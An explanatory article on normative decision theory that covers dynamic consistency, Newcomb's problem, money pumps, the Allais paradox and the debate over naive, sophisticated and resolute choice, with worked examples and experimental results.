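# Whether decision procedures can stay coherent in dynamic and self-referential choice

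## What would it mean for a decision procedure to be coherent?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and values bear on what the agent should choose. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Normative decision theory considers only how beliefs, values and choices should fit together, not whether the agent's goals are good or its beliefs well founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality. A decision procedure is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, values and options and returns a choice or a set of permissible choices.

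Such procedures seem to fail in two kinds of cases. In dynamic cases, the agent makes a series of choices that each look right but together form a plan the agent would have rejected at the outset. In self-referential cases, how good an option is depends on whether the agent chooses it, or on someone's prediction of what the agent will choose. Critics often call a procedure incoherent when it fails in one of these cases, but they use the word for several different faults, and distinguishing these faults requires some apparatus.

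### Decision problems and expected utility

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines a decision problem as a triple of the agent's current credences, its utilities, and the acts available to it. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome.

Utilities come from preferences over gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the person's preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

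The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it may yield, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A and possible states of the world S,

EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S),

where P(S) is the agent's credence in the state and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in it. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives the example of a patient, now at utility 3, who has one of two illnesses and is 40% confident that it is the first. Medicine 1 would bring the patient to 9 if it is the first illness and leave things at 3 if it is the second. Medicine 2 would bring the patient down to 0 in the first case and up to 10 in the second. The expected utilities are 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes Medicine 2.

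### A choice in two stages

When an agent learns something between choices, its credences have to change. The standard rule is conditionalisation. An agent that learns E and nothing else changes its credence in H to P(H | E), which equals P(H and E) divided by P(E).

An example from Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, shows the rule at work. Someone is about to draw one ball from an urn of 90, and the agent knows that 30 are amber, 20 blue and 40 green. The agent can take a safe option now, which pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue. Or it can wait. If it waits and the ball is not green, the agent learns that much and then bets on amber or on blue, winning 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A green ball pays 1 in any case. (The payoffs are utilities.)

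A decision tree for this problem has a choice point at the root, a chance point where the ball turns out green or not, and a second choice point for the bet. A plan, or policy, specifies what to do at every choice point the agent might reach. This problem has three possible plans.

| Plan | Amber (30 balls) | Blue (20 balls) | Green (40 balls) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 65/90 ≈ 0.72 |
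| Wait, then bet on amber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 70/90 ≈ 0.78 |
| Wait, then bet on blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60/90 ≈ 0.67 |

The best plan is to wait and then bet on amber. Suppose the agent waits and the ball is not green. Its credence in amber rises to 30/50 = 0.6 and its credence in blue to 0.4, so amber is still the better bet and the agent does what it planned. The plan and the later choice would agree with other numbers too, because the plan's value in advance is a weighted average of its value in each case. The 0.78 in the table averages the plan's value if the ball is green (1, with probability 40/90) and its value if not (0.6, with probability 50/90). Improving the later part of a plan therefore never lowers the value of the whole plan in advance. Siniscalchi notes that expected utility guarantees dynamic consistency as long as the agent's tastes stay the same and it updates by conditionalisation.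 Dynamic consistency means that the plan that is best in advance agrees with the choices that are best when the time comes.

### Newcomb's problem

Neither the medicine nor the bet has any bearing on which state the world is in. The usual method of tabulating acts against states depends on this, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in an adequate table to be independent of the acts. A student who neglects this condition can reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. She ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing. Where acts and states are connected, the probabilities in the formula have to depend on the act, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence matters.

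Newcomb's problem divides them. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. Whichever choice the agent makes, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.99. The agent knows all this.

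| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an option by how good the world probably is, given that one takes it. It puts conditional probabilities into the formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S).

With utility equal to dollars, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

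Causal decision theory (CDT) judges options by what they would bring about. In David Lewis's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside several others, the states are "dependency hypotheses", complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis,

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K).

The probabilities are no longer conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant hypotheses are that the million is in the box and that it is not, and the agent's choice cannot change which is true. If p is the agent's credence that the million is there, one-boxing scores 1,000,000p and two-boxing scores 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing therefore scores 1,000 more whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

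The two camps can agree on every fact of the case. A causal theorist can grant that one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million dollars, and that one-boxers tend to leave richer, and still hold that an agent should seek good results rather than mere signs of them. Meacham shows how much the theories share by writing a single expected-utility formula with a placeholder for the probability of an outcome "given" an act. Filling the placeholder with conditional credence yields EDT, and filling it with a causal substitute yields CDT. In 1999, James Joyce proved a representation theorem (a result that derives expected utility from conditions on preference) that covers both theories in the same way.

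### Four things "coherent" can mean

The weakest requirement on a decision procedure is that it always return a verdict. Even expected utility theory can fail this requirement. Meacham imagines an agent who may name any natural number n, will receive n dollars, and values every dollar equally. Whatever number the agent names, a larger one would have higher expected utility, so no act maximises expected utility and the theory selects none. Meacham proposes permitting any act with a sufficiently enormous expected utility. This restores a verdict, but it also permits the agent to name a number when it could just as easily have named a larger one.

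A procedure may always return a verdict, yet its verdicts at different times may not fit one plan. Siniscalchi shows this by changing the urn. The agent now knows only that 30 of the 90 balls are amber and that the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. It scores each prospect by its lowest expected utility across all possible compositions, a well-known way of being cautious when probabilities are unknown. In advance, waiting and then betting on blue scores 2/3, because it wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the composition. The safe option scores 1/2 and waiting to bet on amber scores 1/3; the worst case for both is an urn without green balls. The agent therefore plans to wait and bet on blue. Suppose it waits and the ball is not green. A bet on blue now scores 0, because there may be no blue balls, while a bet on amber still scores 1/3, so the agent abandons its plan and bets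 on amber.

Exploitability is a further fault. A procedure is exploitable if some series of offers, each acceptable to its user, would leave the user with a loss it could have avoided for certain. The agent above has not suffered such a loss, because waiting and betting on amber pays 1 on amber, 0 on blue and 1 on green, and neither of the other plans does better in every state. The standard example of exploitation is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a buyer called Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C again, and has $97 left. His preferences never change, but he loses money because they are cyclic.

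The last demand is that the procedure approve of its own use. Pettigrew treats the choice of a decision theory as another decision problem, in which the options are the rival theories and the states specify which problems the agent will go on to face. A theory is self-recommending if it counts itself among the permissible options in that problem. A self-recommending theory can still lead its user to forgo a certain gain. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, recommends itself because every theory yields the lowest possible utility in the worst case, so none does better by Maximin's standard. In an example from Pettigrew's lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), one bookmaker offers a bet that pays £3 if a tennis player wins, at a price of £1, and another offers a bet at the same price that pays £3 if she loses. A Maximin agent who considers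 the offers one at a time refuses both, since each could lose it £1, but accepting both would have earned it £1 whoever won.

An even emptier rule permits every available option. It always returns a verdict and recommends itself, but it forbids none of Alex's trades. Pettigrew proves that expected utility theory, in the form the statistician Leonard Savage gave it in 1954, also recommends itself. Its user keeps to plans in cases like the first urn, but the theory has no answer for the agent who may name any number. A critic who calls a procedure incoherent should therefore say which demand it fails. The demands also differ in importance. A missing verdict in a problem with infinitely many options looks like a gap to fill, while a certain loss in a problem with three computers looks more like a mistake, if indeed the preferences and not the circumstances are to blame.

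### Three questions for a full theory

A complete decision theory must specify how to score a gamble, what to suppose when considering an option, and how earlier choices bear on later ones. Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open.

Expected utility, Maximin and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory are three ways to score a gamble. Buchak's theory lets the agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Pettigrew compares 1 unit for certain with a fair coin toss for 3 units or nothing. The toss has an expected utility of 1.5. On Buchak's theory, a risk-averse agent might square the probability of the gain, score the toss at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, and take the certain unit.

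EDT and CDT can both score gambles by expected utility, but they differ over what to suppose when evaluating an act, so they treat one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as different gambles. Neither formula includes time, so an agent can follow either and still need to know whether a plan it made yesterday gives it any reason to stick to that plan today.

There are four main positions on that last matter. A naive agent does what looks best now without foreseeing that it will later depart from its plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and does what is best given those predictions. A resolute agent carries out the best plan even where it would choose differently if deciding afresh. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by the probabilities it held before certain observations.

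Because a theory needs all three answers, a charge of incoherence usually applies to a combination of them. The cautious agent with the second urn abandons its plan because it scores prospects by their worst case and rescores them after learning that the ball is not green. An agent that had a definite credence for each colour and maximised expected utility would not reverse its plan. Neither would a resolute agent with the same cautious scoring, which would bet on blue as planned. A sophisticated agent with the same caution foresees that it would bet on amber if it waited. Waiting is therefore worth only 1/3 to it, so it takes the safe option, worth 1/2. Its plan and its conduct now agree, but it has given up a plan it valued at 2/3.

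The best-known formal arguments for expected utility are conditional in the same way. The cautious agent violates Independence, the axiom that a prize shared by two gambles should make no difference to which of them is better. (Savage's version is called the sure-thing principle.) If neither bet included the prize for a green ball, the agent would prefer amber to blue in advance as well. Peter Hammond showed that only an agent who maximises expected utility and conditionalises can count on being able to follow whatever path through a decision tree it judged best at the start. Brian Skyrms showed that an expected-utility maximiser who plans to update in any other way will choose a guaranteed loss in some specially built tree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both arguments assume sophisticated choice. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, who defend preferences that violate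 Independence, reject that assumption. Hammond's theorem is sound, but it counts against combining such preferences with sophisticated choice. Whether it also counts against the preferences themselves depends on whether resolute choice is rational.

Newcomb's problem produces a similar pair of verdicts. Before the predictor makes a forecast, an agent can still influence it, so causal reasoning favours cultivating a disposition to one-box. Once the boxes are full, causal reasoning favours taking both. Causal theorists can accept both verdicts by arguing that preparing for a problem and acting in it are different decisions. An opponent will say that the procedure is inconsistent over time. The conflict arises only for an agent who reasons causally and also decides afresh at the boxes. An agent who reasons evidentially at the boxes will one-box, as will one who reasons causally at the start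 and then keeps to the resulting plan.

Whether a decision procedure recommends itself also depends on the combination, and on which decisions the agent expects to face. Pettigrew's proof that expected utility theory recommends itself covers only problems in which the states are independent of the options. Newcomb's problem isn't one of these, so the proof leaves open whether EDT and CDT recommend themselves. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) finds that theories that allow for attitudes to risk undermine themselves only when the agent is uncertain in particular ways about which decisions lie ahead.

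## How can reasonable preferences produce a plan that will not be carried out?

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it reaches a choice point it had allowed for, knows only what it had expected to know there, and prefers something other than what its best plan prescribed. A plan can fail this way without bad luck or unexpected news, and the preferences responsible can look quite ordinary.

### Preferences that run in a cycle

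Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump (A) to two (B) and two to three (C). But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

Comparing options in several respects can also produce cyclic preferences. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz gives an example with a hundred options and a hundred respects. Each option after the first beats the one before it in 99 respects, and the first beats the last in 99. Anyone who prefers whichever option is better in 99 of the 100 respects therefore has cyclic preferences.

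The standard money pump, which cost Alex $3, works on the coffee drinker too. Let A− be A minus a payment so small that she still prefers A− to B. She starts with A, and an exploiter offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. She accepts all three swaps and so pays for the cup she already had. Gustafsson adds that this shows irrationality only if she knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality.

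Even an agent who compares whole plans can adopt one it will not carry out. Every available plan is worse than some other, so the agent cannot pick the best. Gustafsson considers a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats that option and everything it beats. This rule permits B but excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option A− beats. A naive agent may therefore plan to make two swaps and stop at B, but when offered the third swap, it prefers A− to B and drops the plan.

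A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last choice point, uses that to work out its choice at the one before, and continues back to the first. At the third offer it would take A−. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−, so the agent would refuse, because it prefers C to A−. Accepting the first offer would then leave it with C, which it prefers to A, so it swaps once and pays nothing.

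### Discounting the future

Preferences that contain no cycle can still reverse over time. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito traces the modern discussion to the economist Robert Strotz, who in 1956 studied a consumer planning how much to consume at each future date. Even though the consumer correctly predicts their future means and desires, they still depart from the plan that was best at the start.

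An agent can abandon its own plan because of how it discounts later rewards, that is, gives them less weight. Suppose it divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days it must wait, and it can have either 10 units on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. On day 0, the two rewards score 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, they score 10 and 15/2 = 7.5, so it takes the smaller one. Exponential discounting avoids this reversal because it reduces value by the same proportion for every day of waiting. At 10% a day, the agent would compare 10 with 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 on day 10. On day 0, both values would be smaller by the same factor, so it would prefer the larger reward on both days.

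Hammond's "potential addict", which Lotito also discusses, has the same structure without the arithmetic. Someone would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. Failing that, he would rather never start than become addicted. Once he has started, though, he will prefer to go on. A naive agent starts, intending to stop, and ends up addicted, the outcome he ranked last. A sophisticated agent sees that he would not stop, so he rules out that plan and never starts. Strotz called this approach consistent planning. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls it a second-best procedure because it may rule out the best plan.

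The addict may abandon his plan because what he wants changes, but attitudes to risk can lead an agent to abandon a plan even when his tastes stay fixed.

### The Allais paradox as a decision tree

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which most people violate expected utility theory. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 0.10 chance of $5 million, a 0.89 chance of $1 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. The second is between a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Most people take the chance of $5 million.

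No assignment of utilities fits both answers. Once we cancel the terms the options share, the first answer requires 0.11 × u($1m) to exceed 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires the reverse. The two choices differ only in the prize that both options give with the remaining 0.89 probability, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. According to Independence, this shared prize should not affect which option the agent prefers.

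Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows it to make one. List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. The agent counts the worst in full, then adds each further step up, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = u₁ + Σ r(probability of at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summing from i = 2 to n.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If instead r(p) = p², as in the earlier coin toss, and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the certain million scores 1 and the first gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the 0.11 chance of $1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 0.10 chance of $5 million scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The agent therefore has both of the usual preferences.

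Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that these preferences cause trouble when the first choice comes in two stages. With probability 0.89, the agent gets 1 and the problem ends. Otherwise, it chooses between 1 for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 2 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, a plan to gamble gives the same chances as Allais's first gamble, and a plan to take the certain option gives 1 for certain overall.

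| When the agent compares them | Play safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, as whole plans | 1 | 0.9901 |
| At the choice point | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 |

The agent wants to play safe in advance but wants to gamble if it reaches the choice point. Its utilities and the function r are the same at both times, and it has learned only that the outcome with a 0.89 chance did not occur. Its preference changes because r is curved, which makes the weight of a risk depend on what else might have happened. In advance, gambling lowers the probability of getting at least 1 from 1 to 0.99, which reduces the plan's value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, and the 0.10 chance of a second unit adds only 0.01. At the choice point, the same gamble subtracts about 0.17 for the first unit and adds about 0.83 for the second.

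A naive agent values this problem at 1 because it expects to play safe, but then it gambles. A sophisticated agent knows that it will gamble, so it values the problem at 0.9901. The two behave alike if there is nothing to decide before the chance event, but differently if they receive an offer at the start.

### Paying to lose an option and refusing free information

Suppose someone offers to remove the gamble from the tree in return for 0.005 units of utility, deducted from the agent's final outcome. The sophisticated agent accepts, because 0.995 for certain beats 0.9901. It would give up as much as 0.0099. But it could have had 1 for certain by declining the offer and playing safe at the choice point. This agent is therefore exploitable by the definition given earlier, and its foresight leads it to accept the offer.

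The naive agent sees no reason to give anything up to remove an option it does not expect to use. Suppose it is instead offered an extra 0.005 on every outcome if it commits to the gamble at the outset. The naive agent values this offer at 0.9951 and declines, because it expects to get 1. It then gambles anyway, without the bonus, and ends up 0.005 worse off than if it had accepted, whatever the gamble's outcome. The sophisticated agent would have taken the bonus.

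A sophisticated agent with these preferences may also refuse free information. In the one-stage version, the agent must choose between the certain 1 and Allais's first gamble before learning anything, and it takes the certain 1. Suppose it could first learn, for free, whether the 0.89 chance has occurred. If it has, both options yield 1, and if it hasn't, the agent will gamble. Learning the answer therefore turns the one-stage problem into Raiffa's tree and lowers its value from 1 to 0.9901, so the agent prefers not to learn it.

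An expected-utility maximiser never has this reason to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if such an agent conditionalises, looking at free evidence before choosing cannot lower the expected utility of its choice. For any act A and possible pieces of evidence e,

EU(A) = Σ P(e) × EU(A | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × max_B EU(B | e).

The left side is the value of settling on A now, and the right side is the value of looking first and then doing whatever is best given e. Looking is at least as good, because the agent can always ignore what it sees and do A. For the patient with two possible illnesses, the better medicine had an expected utility of 6. A free and perfect test would let the patient take the right medicine in either case, which raises the expected utility to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6.

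Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues for the converse, that every violation of Independence leads to some choice situation in which the agent avoids information. This is more damaging to rival theories. The method, as with the Allais agent, is to find a shared prize that changes the agent's preference and then offer to reveal whether that prize has come up. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that the argument assumes a lottery over lotteries is the same as the single lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities.

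Refusing the information makes sense because the agent predicts that it would lead to a later choice the agent now disfavours. A recovering drinker may stay away from a bar for a similar reason. The objection is that the agent has to treat its own better-informed judgement as a hazard, even though it has no addiction and its values have not changed.

### Why expected utility avoids the reversal

As with the first urn, the value of a plan under expected utility is a weighted average over the branches. The 0.89 branch adds the same amount to both plans here, so it drops out when the agent compares them:

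EU(gamble) − EU(safe) = 1.09 − 1 = 0.09 = 0.11 × (20/11 − 1).

The last bracketed expression is the advantage of gambling at the choice point, so the agent favours the gamble at both times. In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) attributes the convenience of expected utility to this separability, which lets the agent forget the branches it did not take and still follow its original plan. Etchart-Vincent infers from this that an expected-utility maximiser stays consistent even without looking ahead.

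Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned this into an argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility. He considers a rule that picks out the acceptable options at every choice point of a decision tree and always accepts at least one. The theorem has four premises:

- Consequentialism: if two trees put the same set of consequences within reach, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
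- Consistency: the rule accepts the same options at a choice point as it would if the agent faced the rest of the tree as a fresh problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that one can build from the given consequences, with a positive probability on every chance branch.
- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities never makes an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable.

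From the first three premises it follows that the agent chooses by a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence. With continuity, the agent maximises expected utility. (Where the tree contains uncertain events without given probabilities, Hammond needs further conditions to derive the agent's own probabilities.)

Together, the premises rule out the Allais agent's preferences. The agent gambles when it faces the final choice as a fresh problem, so consistency requires it to gamble at the choice point in Raiffa's tree. The tree and the one-stage choice offer the same consequences, so consequentialism requires it to gamble in the one-stage choice too, where it prefers the certain 1. Replacing the shared prize of 1 with nothing does not change the final choice, so the same reasoning requires the gamble whatever the shared prize is, as Independence requires.

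A defender of the Allais preferences therefore has to reject a premise. Sophisticated choice violates consequentialism, because the agent ends up with the gamble in one tree and the certain 1 in the other, even though both options are available in each tree. Resolute choice violates consistency, because the agent plays safe at a choice point where it would gamble if it were starting afresh.

Etchart-Vincent describes a third way out, which is to deny that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to the single gamble with the same overall chances. An agent who does this can first replace the final gamble with its value, 1.65, and then weigh the 0.11 chance of getting it. The plan to gamble then scores 1 + 0.11² × 0.65 ≈ 1.008, slightly more than playing safe, so the reversal disappears. But the agent now scores the same chances of the same prizes at 0.9901 if it learns the result all at once and at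 1.008 if it learns it in stages. People also seem to care how they learn a result, but *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) cites experimental evidence that they are more risk averse when a risk resolves gradually. This agent instead favors the gamble more when it resolves in stages.

Hammond (2022) addresses whether the premises are requirements of rationality in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, which recasts them as a demand that behaviour avoid consequences the agent could have predicted it would regret. He takes the idea from Savage, who had reported the Allais preferences himself and later decided they were a mistake. Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. If the man already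 owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

The comparison is persuasive if the later, narrower view of the choice is right. Someone who values certainty can reply that the agent in the one-stage problem has certainty to lose, while the agent at Raiffa's choice point has already been exposed to risk. In Hammond's framework, anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of the consequences, including past exposure to risk if it matters. The two trees would then offer different consequences, and the agent would not violate the theorem's premises. But an agent who can redescribe consequences freely can satisfy those premises whatever it does, so the argument works only if there is some limit on what counts as a different consequence.

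### What backward induction assumes

The coffee drinker avoided the standard money pump by looking ahead, but in 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works even if she looks ahead. The exploiter makes the same three offers but repeats any she refuses. At the last stage she would accept whatever swap is on offer. Reasoning backward from there, she sees that accepting the first offer leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. She prefers A−, so she accepts and ends up paying for what she already had.

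This calculation depends on what the agent would do at choice points that she could reach only by making a mistake. If refusing the first offer is irrational, then an agent who has refused it has less reason to trust her later choices. Gustafsson shows that this loss of trust can stop the pump. Suppose she predicts that if she accepted the first offer she would go on to blunder and finish with C, whereas refusing would lead to B. On that prediction she should refuse. Her outlook is consistent, because she expects to blunder only after an irrational acceptance. To rule it out, one has to assume that she would still trust her own rationality even after acting irrationally.

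Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, repair the argument with a different series of offers. The agent again starts with A. It can first pay a little to keep A and end the trading, which gives it A−. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines again, it can swap A for C. Accepting either swap also ends the trading. By backward induction, the agent would take C at the last offer. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second. It prefers A− to B, so it pays at the first.

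The conclusion now needs only the modest assumption that, after rational moves, the agent stays rational and trusts itself to choose rationally at any later point that rational moves can reach. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that declining the first offer is rational. The agent then reaches the second offer still trusting itself. Suppose that declining the second offer is also rational. The agent can then expect to take C at the third, but it prefers B to C, so declining the second offer was not rational. It would therefore take B at the second offer. But it prefers A− to B, so declining the first offer was not rational either. This argument does not depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. If its preferences remain cyclic despite price differences of one cent, a longer series of the same kind costs it more than $1 million.

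The same reasoning applies to the offer to remove the gamble from Raiffa's tree. If declining to pay were rational, the agent would still be rational at the choice point and would gamble. Declining would then be worth 0.9901, less than the 0.995 from paying, so declining is not rational. Sophisticated agents with Allais preferences cannot rebut the charge by questioning backward induction.

Rabinowicz accepts that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational. One can argue that the agent never had the free option in any useful sense, because at the first offer it could not make its later self turn down the other swaps. Gustafsson replies that the first choice is reasonable given the preferences, but that the free option is out of reach because those preferences are cyclic. His reply assumes decision-tree separability, the principle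 that only what the agent can still reach is relevant to what it should choose. Resolute agents reject that principle, and infinite series of offers raise further difficulties.

### Naive, resolute and sophisticated people

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tested how people handle such trees. Fifty students at the University of York each worked through twelve trees, in three sets of four with different prizes and probabilities. In one tree, a student could either take a gamble with a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1, or go on. Going on gave a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

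Many people prefer the certain £30 when they face the last choice by itself, but in advance prefer the overall 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £31 or a 25% chance of £30. This pattern, the common ratio effect, violates Independence much as the Allais preferences do. A naive student with these preferences goes on, intending to try for £50, but then takes the £30. That leaves a 25% chance of £30, and the student wins £1 less than they would have with the option they passed up at the start. A sophisticated student takes the £31 option, and a resolute one goes on and tries for the £50.

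Choices alone are weak evidence, because people asked the same question twice give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore also had the students bid for the right to play each tree. The students bid in groups of five, and for one tree drawn at random, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and received the outcome. The bids help separate the types because a naive student values a tree by its best plan, while a sophisticated student values it by what he or she will actually do. For each student, they fitted a version of the risk-weighted formula, with allowance for error, to all 24 choices and bids, and checked which type fitted best.

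| Best-fitting type | All 50 students | The 28 who clearly departed from expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |

The right-hand column is more informative, because the three types behave alike if they maximise expected utility. Only one of those 28 students was best described as sophisticated, although many economic models of people who discount the future unevenly assume sophistication. The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito, who suggest that the 15 minutes the students had to spend on each set of trees gave them time to work out a plan and see the point of keeping to it.

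The proportions differ in other tasks. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, asked people to divide a sum of money in two successive decisions with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive.

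## Is it rational to keep to a plan one would no longer choose?

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who introduced the idea of resolute choice, holds that people who choose as the resolute York students did are not necessarily making a mistake. His critics reply that an agent should do whatever looks best at each choice point, and that having planned something else is no reason to do it.

### McClennen's argument

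Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives an example of the problem. A worker likes to stream a TV show during her coffee break. Before the break, she prefers watching one episode to none, and none to two, because two would leave her work unfinished. Once she has watched the first, she prefers two episodes to one and one to none. Later, she returns to her original ranking.

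If she is naive, she plans to watch one episode but watches two. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would watch two, so she watches none. If she is resolute, she watches one and goes back to work. The sophisticated result is awkward because she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break.

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues that sophisticated agents typically lose out in this way. Some use resources to restrict their later options, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. This also reduces their freedom and is hard to undo if circumstances change. A resolute agent gets the outcome it wanted without restricting its options. McClennen puts two limits on resolute choice. New information about the outcomes can release the agent from its plan. The plan must also lead to an outcome that the agent prefers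 to the sophisticated one, both earlier and later, so that the earlier self cooperates with the later one rather than dominating it.

Resolute choice conflicts with decision-tree separability. In Gustafsson's version of this principle, whether an option is rational at a choice point does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent cannot reach from there. McClennen's version is the premise that Hammond calls consistency.

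McClennen argues that separability is a further assumption, not part of what it means to care about consequences, as many decision theorists hold. After the first episode, the worker's earlier preferences favour stopping and her present ones favour going on. The principle that she should seek the consequences she prefers does not settle which set of preferences she should use. Decision theorists reject naive choice because sophisticated agents do better by their own standards. McClennen applies the same test to separability and says that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones.

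*Justifying Rational Choice* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out three conditions from McClennen's work. No way of choosing can satisfy all three when preferences shift as the worker's do.

| Way of choosing | Episodes watched | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Two | An acceptable plan stays acceptable while the agent carries it out |
| Sophisticated | None | The agent plans for the same outcome whether it can choose in one step or needs several |
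| Resolute | One | Separability |

*The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's main book on the subject, describes the objection that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. If so, the worker's real options are two episodes or none, and she loses nothing by watching none. McClennen answers that the only obstacle is her own disposition to decide afresh, and that she has good reason to change it. The York results suggest that some people manage to carry out their resolutions, at least over a few minutes and for small sums.

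### What a resolution changes

Suppose the worker stops after one episode, as planned. She may have an inner commitment, so that she would still rather watch another but treats the matter as settled. Or her preference may have changed, perhaps because she values keeping to her plans. Her current preference may also depend on earlier parts of the decision tree, including possibilities that are now gone, whether or not she ever made a plan.

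McClennen defends inner commitment. Someone who simply likes keeping to plans poses no challenge to separability, because the satisfaction is part of what she gets by stopping. McClennen's resolute agent instead keeps to such plans because doing so gets it more of what it wants. Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, has moved towards the idea that the agent's preference changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his work from 2014 and 2018 suggests that when rationality calls for keeping to a plan, the agent may be under rational pressure to bring its preferences into line with the plan.

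The economist Mark Machina took the remaining view in 1989. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, quotes his remark that a risk an agent has borne but that never materialised is "gone in the sense of having been consumed". On his view, the risk is still relevant to the agent's next choice, just as the first course of a dinner is relevant to the choice of a second.

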